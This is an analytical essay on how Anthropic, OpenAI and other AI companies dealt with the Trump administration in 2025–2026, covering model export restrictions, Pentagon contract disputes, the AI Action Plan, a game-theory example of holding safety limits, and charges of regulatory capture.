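# Did accommodating the Trump administration gain safety-minded AI companies influence or cost them independence?

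## What do accommodation, influence and independence mean here?

In late June 2026 the US government was restricting the newest models of both OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies that make ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI held back the wide release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June because the Trump administration had asked it to. About 20 companies got the model with government approval, Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On 12 June the government had issued an order barring all foreign nationals from Anthropic's strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then switched both off for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time, the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

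Up to that point the two companies had treated the administration very differently. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had become the largest single donor to MAGA Inc., a political fund that backs Trump. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly urged friends to vote for Kamala Harris in 2024, and early in 2026 the company refused contract terms that the Pentagon wanted and OpenAI accepted. Kahn (2026), in *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government*, argued that the companies' positions that June were only superficially alike, because Anthropic had had "a far rougher ride". That seems right, but both companies lost control for a while over who could use their best product. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days, and GPT-5.6's general release was held up for 13 days.

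Since January 2025, every company that builds the most capable AI systems has had to decide how far to praise, fund, serve or oppose Donald Trump's second administration. The decision is hardest for companies that say they fear a catastrophe from AI, because they want rules that the administration already opposed when it took office. They may have no say in those rules if they keep their distance, but getting close to the administration may leave them unable to object to anything.

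### The companies

Six companies matter most, and they have declared their concern about catastrophic risk in quite different forms.

Anthropic has gone furthest among the safety-minded companies, since it presents itself as devoted to AI safety and wants a law that would bind its own products. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the June order but repeated that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. OpenAI has an internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the model had not crossed the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

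Google and xAI's plainest declarations of concern about AI are remarks by their leaders. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called the probability of an AI catastrophe "definitely non-zero", and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has written of overwhelming "existential dread". Transformer, a weekly AI policy newsletter, quoted both in its July 2025 issue *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*. Microsoft, which sells other companies' models alongside its own, and Meta have published policies on dangerous capabilities but have not made AI's dangers central to their public identity.

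Some of these forms commit a company more firmly than others. A chief executive's remark binds nobody, and a company can rewrite its own framework, but it could not later waive a statute it had asked for. That is also why rivals and some officials suspect the motives of a company that asks for one.

### The officials

Trump has moved between indifference and hostility to the subject. In September 2026 he said the fear that a superintelligence could threaten human existence was a hoax and that he would not allow a slowdown, as CBS News reported in *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*. Vice President JD Vance, who has played a key part in technology policy, was already worried as a senator in 2024 that early regulation would entrench the leading companies.

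David Sacks, a venture investor and Anthropic's most persistent critic, was the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, meaning that it was shaping regulation to protect itself from competitors. Reuters reported on 26 March 2026 that he was leaving the post to co-chair the president's council of science and technology advisers, but in September CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI. In that interview he called the fears about AI "a panic".

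Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, heads the department that restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 and also houses the government's main body for testing AI. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, dealt directly with Amodei during that dispute. Bessent told Amodei that keeping Fable on the market was "a bad decision", according to a Politico account that Kahn cites.

Pete Hegseth is secretary of the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, and Emil Michael is his under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth has called Amodei "an ideological lunatic", and Michael has called him a liar with "a God-complex". Hegseth has kept his post, though by November he was fighting impeachment charges (Myers, 2026, *Hegseth denounces impeachment charges in rare press briefing*).

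Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, spent about eight months directing the departments that work on AI policy, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. On 6 November 2026, days after Republicans lost control of Congress, Trump replaced her with Stephen Miller, as LAist reported in *Trump replaces Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller as chief of staff* (2026). Goodwill with one official is less dependable than a rule, because any company that had built a relationship with Wiles had to start again with somebody else.

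### Four terms

**Accommodation** is conduct meant to please or serve the administration. It includes praise, donations, hires chosen for their politics, contracts on the government's terms, and silence when a company disagrees. Whether an act counts depends on its purpose, which outsiders mostly have to infer, since a company may praise a policy because it likes the policy.

**Access** means meetings, invitations and consultation. It may or may not change any decision.

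**Influence** is a change in government policy that would not have happened without the company's effort. This standard is deliberately demanding because companies and officials both have reasons to present ordinary contact as influence.

**Independence** is a company's ability to criticise the government, refuse its requests and keep its own safety limits without suffering consequences it can't bear. A company can lose it by promising too much, or because the government makes refusal ruinous, even if the company keeps every promise to itself. Formally, companies decide whether to release their models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 bars mandatory federal licensing, and in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) a White House official insisted that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". But Amodei had reportedly turned down a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and an export control order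 forced his company to withdraw it anyway.

Access to the government is not the same as influence over it, as OpenAI's experience in June shows. The company had been previewing GPT-5.6 to the government for a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House early in June. Yet according to Axios, OpenAI had expected at most a staggered release and did not foresee that the government would approve customers one by one. OpenAI complied, but wrote publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

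Meta's case is similar. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund and now sits on the advisory council that Sacks co-chairs (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*), but he did not get the government to drop its antitrust suit against Meta.

A government contract is a sale, which is different from access or influence. Buying a service does not oblige the government to take the company's advice on regulation. The US military used Claude widely, mostly through the data company Palantir, in the same months that Sacks was denouncing Anthropic, and that business did not protect Anthropic when it refused new terms. But a contract can reduce a company's independence, because it gives the company revenue to lose and specifies in writing what the company may no longer refuse.

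### Three checks on a claim of influence

When a company says that its cooperation paid off, or a critic says that it was wasted, three checks help to sort the claim:

- Did the policy actually change, or only its tone?
- Had the company asked for something that others had not?
- Does another cause explain the change?

The general release of GPT-5.6 is a useful test of whether accommodation brought influence. OpenAI had argued that accepting the limits was the strongest path to broad availability, and on 7 July it announced a public launch for two days later. So something did change, although the White House official denied that OpenAI had needed permission. The case for influence is weaker when judged by what OpenAI had asked for, which was a wide release and a repeatable process for future models. Anthropic wanted much the same. The release could also be explained by further tests at the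 Center for AI Standards and Innovation and by the technical staff OpenAI sent to Washington to answer questions. Cooperation may well have sped up those tests, which is a real benefit to a business but falls short of influence over policy.

Under these checks, a company will sometimes not get credit it deserves. If every company asks for the same thing and gets it, none earns clear credit, even though their joint effort may have decided the matter. The evidence is also thin in places where it should be strong. The government never published its June order against Anthropic, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out, so outsiders know its terms mainly from Anthropic.

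### From opposition to accommodation

The companies' conduct ranges from open opposition to full accommodation, with selective cooperation in between. A company in open opposition publicly fights a policy or refuses a demand. A company that cooperates selectively helps with what it agrees with and says so when it disagrees. A company that accommodates fully does not voice disagreement in public.

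Meta is closest to that far end. Besides Zuckerberg's donation, it put a Trump ally, Dana White, on its board and hired Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. OpenAI is somewhat short of it. Brockman's donations and the Pentagon contract are clearly accommodation, but the company objected in writing to the GPT-5.6 process while complying with it. With xAI, it is hard to say who was accommodating whom, because Musk was for a time part of the administration. Google and Microsoft are harder to place because they work closely with the government and seldom disagree with it in public, which could reflect either agreement or caution.

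Anthropic has both resisted and accommodated the administration. It lobbied against a ban on state AI laws, dropped two law firms that had settled with Trump, and refused the Pentagon. It also backed the administration's AI strategy, signed a White House pledge on AI education, and worked with several departments for ten weeks on the executive order of 2 June. After the Pentagon dispute, it engaged Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm well connected to Trump's circle, and hired veterans of Trump's first term. Kahn writes that the company "has refused to flatter or appease the White House", yet his article lists most of these steps. It would be fairer to say that Anthropic accommodated the administration late and in small ways, and held out where it had made public promises.

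When its models came back online, Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models, dedicated research teams and a significant allocation of computing power. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, saw this as a possible thaw in relations and noted that the company had a stock market listing to protect. But Anthropic had favoured government testing long before June, so the promise could be both accommodation and sincere policy, and the timing alone doesn't show which it was more.

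### Four pieces of policy

**Preemption** here means federal action that blocks or overrides state AI laws. The most direct attempt was a proposed ten-year ban on such laws, usually called the moratorium. The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

**The AI Action Plan** is the administration's AI strategy, which the White House released on 23 July 2025. Safety advocates had expected worse. Transformer noted with some relief that the plan called for government investment in safety research, though it gave no amount, and that it didn't propose a full moratorium on state laws.

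**CAISI**, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models. It grew out of the AI Safety Institute that the Biden administration set up. In the summer of 2026, its researchers tested GPT-5.6 and the safeguards on Fable 5.

**A supply chain risk designation** is a finding that bars a supplier's products from covered Pentagon work. The Pentagon applied it to Anthropic after the company refused to drop its bans on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI accepted any-lawful-use terms, which let the government use a model for any purpose the law permits.

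### Timeline

- **1 July 2025:** The Senate strikes out the moratorium on state AI laws.
- **23 July 2025:** The White House publishes the AI Action Plan.
- **October 2025:** Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, and Amodei publishes a reply.
- **February–March 2026:** The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk; OpenAI signs its own Pentagon contract.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump issues an executive order on advanced AI that rules out mandatory licensing.
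- **12 June 2026:** Export controls force Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- **26 June 2026:** OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request; some US organisations regain Mythos 5.
- **1 and 9 July 2026:** Fable 5 returns worldwide, and GPT-5.6 goes on general release.
- **August 2026:** A federal judge in California rules the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic illegal.
- **29 September 2026:** AI companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments.
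- **6 November 2026:** Miller replaces Wiles as White House chief of staff.

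## What are the arguments for cooperating and for opposing?

People who favour cooperating with the administration expect officials to listen to companies they know and trust, while those who favour opposing it expect officials to take what a friendly company offers and then ask for more.

### The case for cooperation

Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that in June 2026 officials were using "improvised channels" to decide who could use the strongest models. When officials improvise, a company has no hearing to attend or regulator to petition, so it matters a great deal whether the right people will talk to it.

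After the June export controls, officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" Trump's executive order. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) concluded that governing AI was "coming down to speaking President Trump's language". In *Regulation for Thee, Not for Me*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) thought Anthropic probably had the better technical argument. He still wanted it to give way more often, as long as it stopped short of breaking, because "you must often bend to get your way". Anthropic had already lost goodwill by lobbying against the moratorium, which led White House staff working on AI to see it as an obstacle, according to Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*.

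Government testing also needs the companies' help. The June order asks developers for up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before release, and the testers need people who know how its safeguards work. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, told Axios that there had to be "a partnership between companies themselves and some kind of regulatory involvement". Under an older, informal version of that partnership, security agencies did not formally approve new models but kept the right to object, according to Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (2026). The post predicted that this arrangement would break down once somebody demanded a formal answer about what was allowed. The government's need for help is an argument for technical cooperation, which a company can offer without praising or funding anyone.

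Another argument for cooperating is financial. A company that can't pay for the next generation of models falls behind, and officials have less reason to consult it. Direct government sales are a weak basis for this argument, at least for Anthropic. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, put the company's Pentagon agreement at $200 million over two years and its revenue at a rate of $7 billion a year. The agreement was worth about 1.4% of annual revenue, and a much smaller share by August 2026, when the rate had reportedly reached $65 billion.

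The larger danger of opposing the government is that it can damage a company's other business. In Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business*, Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, said it would be "a death blow" if the Pentagon barred its contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all. Opposition can also put off investors. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Cost of Conscience* (2026) reports that 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, declined to join a $30 billion Anthropic funding round and cited the company's advocacy of regulation.

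The last argument for cooperation is that a less careful company will replace one that refuses. OpenAI, Google and xAI were available to do the work that Anthropic lost. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon claimed to have moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. If that is right, Anthropic's refusal mostly changed which company's models the military used, and on what terms.

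Safety-minded companies use similar reasoning to justify building dangerous technology. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), a longstanding critic of the AI companies, summarized it as the claim that they can "race more safely than the competition". He was unsure whether that could be moral, but argued that anyone who relies on it takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that make it necessary. It seems fair to expect the same of companies that cooperate with the government. There is nearly always a less careful rival, so without some such duty companies could use the argument to justify any concession.

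### The case for opposition

Amodei told Fortune in October 2025 that when Anthropic disagreed with the White House, "we're going to say so". One reason to speak up is that officials can use a company's silence or praise politically. An endorsement from a company known for its warnings is more useful to a deregulating administration than one from a company that never worried, because officials can cite it as evidence that even the worried are satisfied.

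In an article on Amodei's and Altman's proposals, The New Republic pointed to the oil industry as a precedent. Before the 2015 climate talks in Paris, Shell, Saudi Aramco and others announced their support for an effective agreement, whose goals ended up non-binding. Oil companies kept lobbying against rules they disliked and later dropped most of their climate plans. The magazine acknowledged that AI executives, unlike oil executives, have been among the most vocal about the dangers of their own products. Amodei made a related accusation against rivals in a leaked message to staff in March 2026, saying they had colluded with the Pentagon on "safety theater" to placate their employees, Kahn reported. He later apologised for the message's tone.

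Opponents of accommodation also fear that each concession invites another demand. Anthropic had made a particular effort to supply the military, and Amodei told CBS that its "leaning forward" came from patriotism (Fortune, 2026). The Pentagon still pressed for unrestricted use. *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) quotes Amodei's reply that the company "cannot in good conscience accede". It isn't clear that the earlier cooperation caused the later demand, since the Pentagon might have made it of any supplier. The effect on other companies is easier to predict. Punishing a company for its limits teaches the industry that "responsibility is a liability", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights put it, and the next company may then give in sooner.

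Credibility with staff and customers is harder to rebuild than a relationship with an official. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a Washington group that argues for AI regulation from the right, told Kahn that if Anthropic shifted its stance it might alienate its employees, who are scarce and in demand, and consumers who had come to Claude because the company did not bow to the Pentagon. That limits how far the company can accommodate the administration. But Steinhauser also thought Anthropic had "probably underestimated the necessity of building relationships".

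Staff at other companies gave his argument some support. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Stands Firm Against Demands for Its Technology by the Pentagon* reports that more than 300 Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter backing Anthropic's limits. Employees of both companies then backed Anthropic's lawsuit in a court brief, Fortune (2026) reported. But signing a letter is a much smaller commitment than changing jobs. Siegler also noticed a growing feeling among partners and customers that they had to accept Anthropic's terms or leave.

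Finally, officials can take back what they grant as a favour. The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, noted that when Lutnick lifted the June export controls, his letter reserved the right to reimpose them "should circumstances change". On 2 September he declared Anthropic "back on the right side" with the administration (Curi, 2026, *Lutnick*). Three weeks later Trump's allies were campaigning to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*). These allies are not the administration, and Lutnick may not have changed his mind, but his approval did not protect Amodei for long. The Institute for Law & AI wanted Congress to replace such improvised government action, which offers "no due process for the affected company", with legislation. A cabinet secretary could not revoke a statute by letter, although Congress could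 still repeal it.

A company might also have leverage that depends little on whether it praises or criticises the administration. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the White House was edging towards taking Anthropic back because its models were "too powerful to ignore".

### A two-company example

Much of this disagreement depends on what a company expects its rivals to do. An example with invented numbers illustrates how. Suppose companies A and B each have a contract that bans some military use of their models, and the Pentagon asks both to drop the ban. Each must choose without knowing the other's choice. Each number represents everything a company gains or loses, and higher is better.

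| | B holds the limit | B drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds the limit** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −2, B gets 4 |
| **A drops the limit** | A gets 4, B gets −2 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B holds. If A holds, it can expect 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is 7*p* − 2. If A drops the limit, it can expect 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2*p* + 2. Holding has the higher expected value only when 7*p* − 2 is greater than 2*p* + 2, so A would need to be more than 80% sure that B will hold, even though both companies do best when both hold.

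The threshold is this high partly because the government punishes a lone holder. If the government only bought elsewhere, the lone holder might get 0 instead of −2, and the threshold would fall to 67%. The effects on staff and customers that Steinhauser describes can lower it further. If the punishment stays but customers and recruits reward the lone holder with 3, it ends up with 1, and holding is the better choice when *p* exceeds 50%. In general, if the lone holder gets *s*, the threshold is (2 − *s*)/(3 − *s*), and once *s* rises above 2, holding is better whatever B does.

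In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described a related problem, in which no lab could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, dropping the limit would be the better choice whatever the rival did, which is not true in the example here. The example would become a prisoner's dilemma if the company that dropped its limit alone got 6 instead of 4, perhaps because it took over all of its rival's government work. Keeping the limit would then be the worse choice, however confident the company was that B would keep its own.

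Reassurance about what the others will do doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, but it could be enough in the example as first set out. The Google and OpenAI employees seem to have thought their situation was like the example. They wrote in their letter that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

The example leaves out the government's choices, which include how to punish a company and whether to make another demand after both companies give in. It also includes only two companies. If A needed three rivals to hold, and each independently had a 90% chance of holding, all three would do so only 73% of the time, which is below the original threshold. The companies meet repeatedly, so either could later punish the other for giving way. The numbers cover only the effects on the companies, not on people under surveillance or soldiers who rely on the models.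 A company that regards a limit as a moral commitment may keep it even at a loss.

### The regulatory capture charge

Some critics object to what safety-minded companies want from government. If they are right, it is worse for a company to gain influence by cooperating than to try and fail.

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. In his account, the company frightens the government into writing strict rules that startups and open-source developers can't afford to follow. Adam Thierer made a similar case about costs in testimony to Congress, asking lawmakers to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room facing hundreds of different definitions and compliance requirements. In August 2026, Sacks added that a regulator, "a DMV for AI", would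 hold up models for approval while China went ahead. He wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while his own side thought it "too powerful to centralize". Kahn (2026) reports these remarks in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*. Sacks had been warning since 2023 that leading labs would seek rules only they could meet, so the charge is older than his quarrel with Anthropic.

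In *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, the newsletter writer Alberto did not doubt the company's honesty, but argued that it gains in two ways from warning about a dangerous model. The warning signals to investors that the model is the best and to officials that they must act. The June order required nothing, but it let labs that gave early access become "trusted partners", and corporate buyers might then avoid any lab without that status. Alberto also thought the new system looked "like a generalization of what Anthropic already does", in which case Anthropic would have the least to change.

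Critics on the right cite Anthropic's position on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In July 2026 OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and hundreds of other companies signed a letter supporting a permissive policy towards these models, which Anthropic declined to sign. Bokhari (2026), in *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep*, acknowledged that Amodei did not want to ban them. But he thought two measures Amodei supported could restrict them severely: mandatory safety testing and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which means training a new model on an existing one's output. In the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* (2026), Jon Decker of the advocacy group American Commitment accused Anthropic of "begging" for the government intervention that then hit it and OpenAI.

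Critics on the left share the suspicion but want more regulation. The New Republic called Amodei and Altman "executives with a financial interest in a regulatory regime" that preserves their business. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought Trump was foolish to reject regulation but wanted somebody other than Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. These critics had reason to worry about the companies' role, since by July the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each proposed a body to set standards for frontier models and limit access to dangerous ones, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

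Some defenders answer by accusing the critics of the same thing, though a critic's conflict of interest doesn't make the criticism wrong. 404 Media remarked that Sacks and Musk had found a better way to shape the rules for their own benefit, by working for the president. Mike Masnick (2026), who edits the technology blog Techdirt, mocked investors who had feared that Biden would shut down powerful models and then cheered when Trump did it. Sacks was more consistent than those investors. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports his warning in June that restricting access to the best American models could undercut Trump's own strategy.

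The better replies concern what the rules contain. Anthropic backed SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. In August 2026 he added that the company tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies, itself included, while "advantaging" smaller ones. Congress has considered thresholds even further above the size of a startup run from a dorm room. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would require outside audits only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Kahn noted more generally that San Francisco regulates its restaurants quite heavily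 and still has more than 3,000 of them.

These replies are a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush startups, but a weaker one to concerns about the power of the few leading AI companies. Amodei argued that harming startups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers, but Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) worry about startups' dependence on the labs. A lab that sells a model to startups can also build products that compete with theirs, so Ramzanali and Wheeler want to bar labs from discriminating on price, speed or quality. An exemption for small companies doesn't address that problem, and it doesn't help a large company that publishes its model weights.

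A draft federal bill from Anthropic, leaked in October 2026, raised the opposite worry, that the company might want rules too weak to bind it. The draft would have overridden some state laws. It would also have required the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court, using an independent evaluator's assessment, before it could block a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, argued that such a substantial power needed a safeguard against abuse, which is an understandable concern after the sudden order in June. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the government should be able to halt a model first and argue afterwards. He also objected that the lab would pick the evaluator, and thought Anthropic seemed to be putting its business interests first.

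A week later, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the draft "not clearly superior to passing nothing" in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, given how much state law it would have displaced. He wants strict safety rules and often praises the company, so hostility like Sacks's doesn't explain his verdict. Cimino promised to revise the language on state laws and said it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds.

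## Did praising the AI Action Plan change policy?

Anthropic praised the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, the day the White House released it, so the praise could have affected what officials did afterward but not the plan's contents. If the company influenced the plan, it did so earlier, through the recommendations it sent to the White House in March or through private conversations.

### What the companies asked for in March 2025

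In February, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited suggestions for the plan. NITRD, the federal research programme that helped collect them, published 10,068 responses. The companies had a good idea of what the new administration wanted to hear. Trump had already rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, and Vance had told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

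Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* noted that the companies seldom used the word "safety" in their submissions. It compared Anthropic, where the columnist's partner works, to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter, because the company presented AI's risks as a matter of national security.

Anthropic (2025) predicted that AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners could emerge in late 2026 or 2027, and made requests in six areas: security testing, chip export controls, lab security, energy, government adoption and economic monitoring. It said that developers should have to test their models if evidence showed critical national security risks, but it left that requirement out of its list of recommendations. On testing, it asked only that the government first become able to gather the evidence.

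Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposed that AI companies voluntarily share information with the government in return for relief from state laws, and counted 781 AI bills in the states that year. Google also requested preemption of state laws in its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), and complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". Microsoft wanted a modernised electricity grid, permits for data centres and access to government data, while Meta's priority was to keep the government from restricting open-weight models, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI*.

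Most of Anthropic's requests overlapped with those of at least one of these four companies, and most appeared in the plan in some form.

| Anthropic's request | Similar requests from the other four | What the plan contained |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing of powerful models for security risks | OpenAI; Google in looser form | Testing by CAISI in partnership with developers |
| Tighter chip export controls, including on Nvidia's H20 | OpenAI in part; Google wanted lighter rules | Stronger enforcement and controls on chipmaking parts; nothing on the H20 |
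| Better security at AI labs | OpenAI and Google in part | Cooperation with labs against hackers and insiders; standards for military data centres |
| 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 | OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, without that target | Faster permits and federal land; no target |
| AI throughout the federal government | OpenAI, Google and Meta; Microsoft for defence | Frontier models for all staff whose work could benefit |
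| Better data on AI's economic effects | No clear equivalent | Labour-market studies and a research hub |

### How much of the plan was Anthropic's?

The plan lists recommended actions for federal agencies, grouped under innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy. Its text, as recorded in the AI policy database AGORA (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), does not require developers to publish safety tests.

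Anthropic can't take much credit for the plan's energy measures. Trump had made energy supply a priority on his first day in office, as Anthropic acknowledged in its submission. The plan opens federal land to data centres and power plants, as Anthropic had suggested, but its new exemptions from environmental review are closer to what OpenAI requested.

The plan matches Anthropic's request more closely on government adoption. Anthropic wanted the government to find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add AI wherever appropriate, which would in effect give every government worker an AI assistant. The plan requires agencies to give frontier language models to all employees whose work could benefit, as far as is practicable. But Anthropic was one of several companies with something to sell that pushed for federal adoption. Lehane had called it "unacceptably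 low", Google wanted quicker procurement, and Meta wanted agencies to use open models.

The plan's provisions on testing are a more likely case of influence, because the government's testing body, the AI Safety Institute, was in danger. In March, Platformer described it as "currently being gutted". Anthropic urged the administration to preserve the institute and to develop security evaluations "in partnership with frontier AI developers". In June the Commerce Department renamed it CAISI, and the plan then assigned it to evaluate frontier models, also "in partnership with frontier AI developers".

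The wording is suggestive, but the phrase is fairly ordinary. OpenAI had proposed "reimagining" the institute as a single "front door" to the government for AI companies, with cooperation on a "purely voluntary" basis. CAISI resembles that proposal at least as much as Anthropic's. Just Security reported that the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that worries about overregulation, also wanted to keep the institute and refocus it. Anthropic was probably one of several organizations that helped save CAISI.

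Anthropic got less of what it wanted on lab security. It had requested channels between AI labs and intelligence agencies, modelled on the centres through which companies in critical industries warn each other of threats. The plan includes such a centre for AI, but it is meant to share warnings across critical infrastructure, not to connect labs with intelligence agencies. The plan's new standards for high-security data centres cover military and intelligence use, whereas Anthropic wanted standards for the computing clusters that train and run models generally. Anthropic and OpenAI had also requested faster security clearances, which the plan omits.

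Anthropic's most distinctive success was on economic monitoring, since the other companies' proposals on work were mostly about training. It had suggested that Census Bureau surveys ask about AI use and that the White House examine how AI might change the tax base. The plan does not mention AI's effect on the tax base, but it tells federal statisticians to study AI's effects on jobs and wages, and creates a hub in the Labor Department to plan for a range of possible impacts. Monitoring was also one of the easiest requests to grant, because it restricted no company and the studies would use data that agencies already collected.

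Companies on friendlier terms with the White House did not get everything they wanted either. *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (Axios, 2025) lists permissive copyright rules among the industry's common requests, and Meta wanted Trump to declare by executive order that training on public data was lawful. The plan does not mention copyright. On state laws, it mainly tells agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they distribute funding, which is much less than OpenAI and Google requested. Meta did better on open-weight models, which have their own section in the plan.

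### What Anthropic praised and what it criticised

Anthropic's response to the plan called its emphasis on preventing misuse and preparing for future risks "appropriate and excellent". The company welcomed CAISI's role and urged the administration to keep investing in it. It also commended the plan's support for research into interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and control, the study of how to keep a model from doing harm even if it can't be trusted. Neither field was among the six requests in March, though Amodei had argued publicly for interpretability research in April.

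In one place Anthropic made the plan sound closer to its own proposals than it was. It said the plan recommended that the White House budget office address "resource constraints, procurement limitations, and programmatic obstacles". That phrase comes from Anthropic's March submission and does not appear in the plan. The plan's nearest equivalents are a shared purchasing system for AI models and a review of regulations that hinder AI.

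Anthropic also didn't mention a procurement change that could easily affect it. Under the plan, the government should buy only from developers whose language models are free from "top-down ideological bias". Officials already suspected Anthropic of being left-wing, so it had reason to worry about who would judge whether its models were biased. Its silence looks tactful, although it may have had no objection.

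Anthropic wanted leading developers to report publicly on their safety testing and "would have liked to see the [plan] do more on this topic". The newsletter Transformer made a similar criticism of the plan's "evaluations ecosystem", which it said is of limited use if companies don't have to evaluate their models. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that the plan was also a "missed opportunity" to discuss losing control of AI.

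But in March Anthropic had asked the administration only to "encourage" companies to share more about how they develop and test models, not to require it. Amodei didn't propose a binding federal standard until June. The company may have thought in March that a mandate had no chance. Google opposed disclosures that might reveal trade secrets and warned that they could give attackers "a roadmap", as Just Security reported. So the omission of transparency from the plan doesn't show that officials weighed the idea and rejected it, but it does suggest that Anthropic's careful language in March had not interested them in it.

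Anthropic's praise was not unusual enough to earn it much gratitude, because other companies praised the plan too. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, called it "incredibly important" on television, according to Fox Business' *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares as Meta*. OpenAI (2025) wrote in October that it was "pleased" that the plan recognized AI's importance to the national interest.

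### Chips for China

Anthropic's other criticism concerned Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. It is a better test of influence because the two companies wanted different things.

Nvidia introduced the H20 in 2024 for sale in China, where American rules barred its best chips. Anthropic called this a loophole in March 2025. The H20 was worse than Nvidia's H100 for initial training but excelled at generating text. That matters because developers now improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes a huge number of attempts and learns from the successful ones.

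The following month, the government required a licence for H20 sales to China, which effectively stopped them. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. Anthropic had asked for the licence requirement, and none of the other four companies had named the chip. But Lehane had suggested that controls could cover chips for large-scale inference (running trained models), a description that fits the H20 well enough. Members of Congress from both parties had also called for restrictions. Anthropic may deserve some of the credit for the policy, though it lasted only three months.

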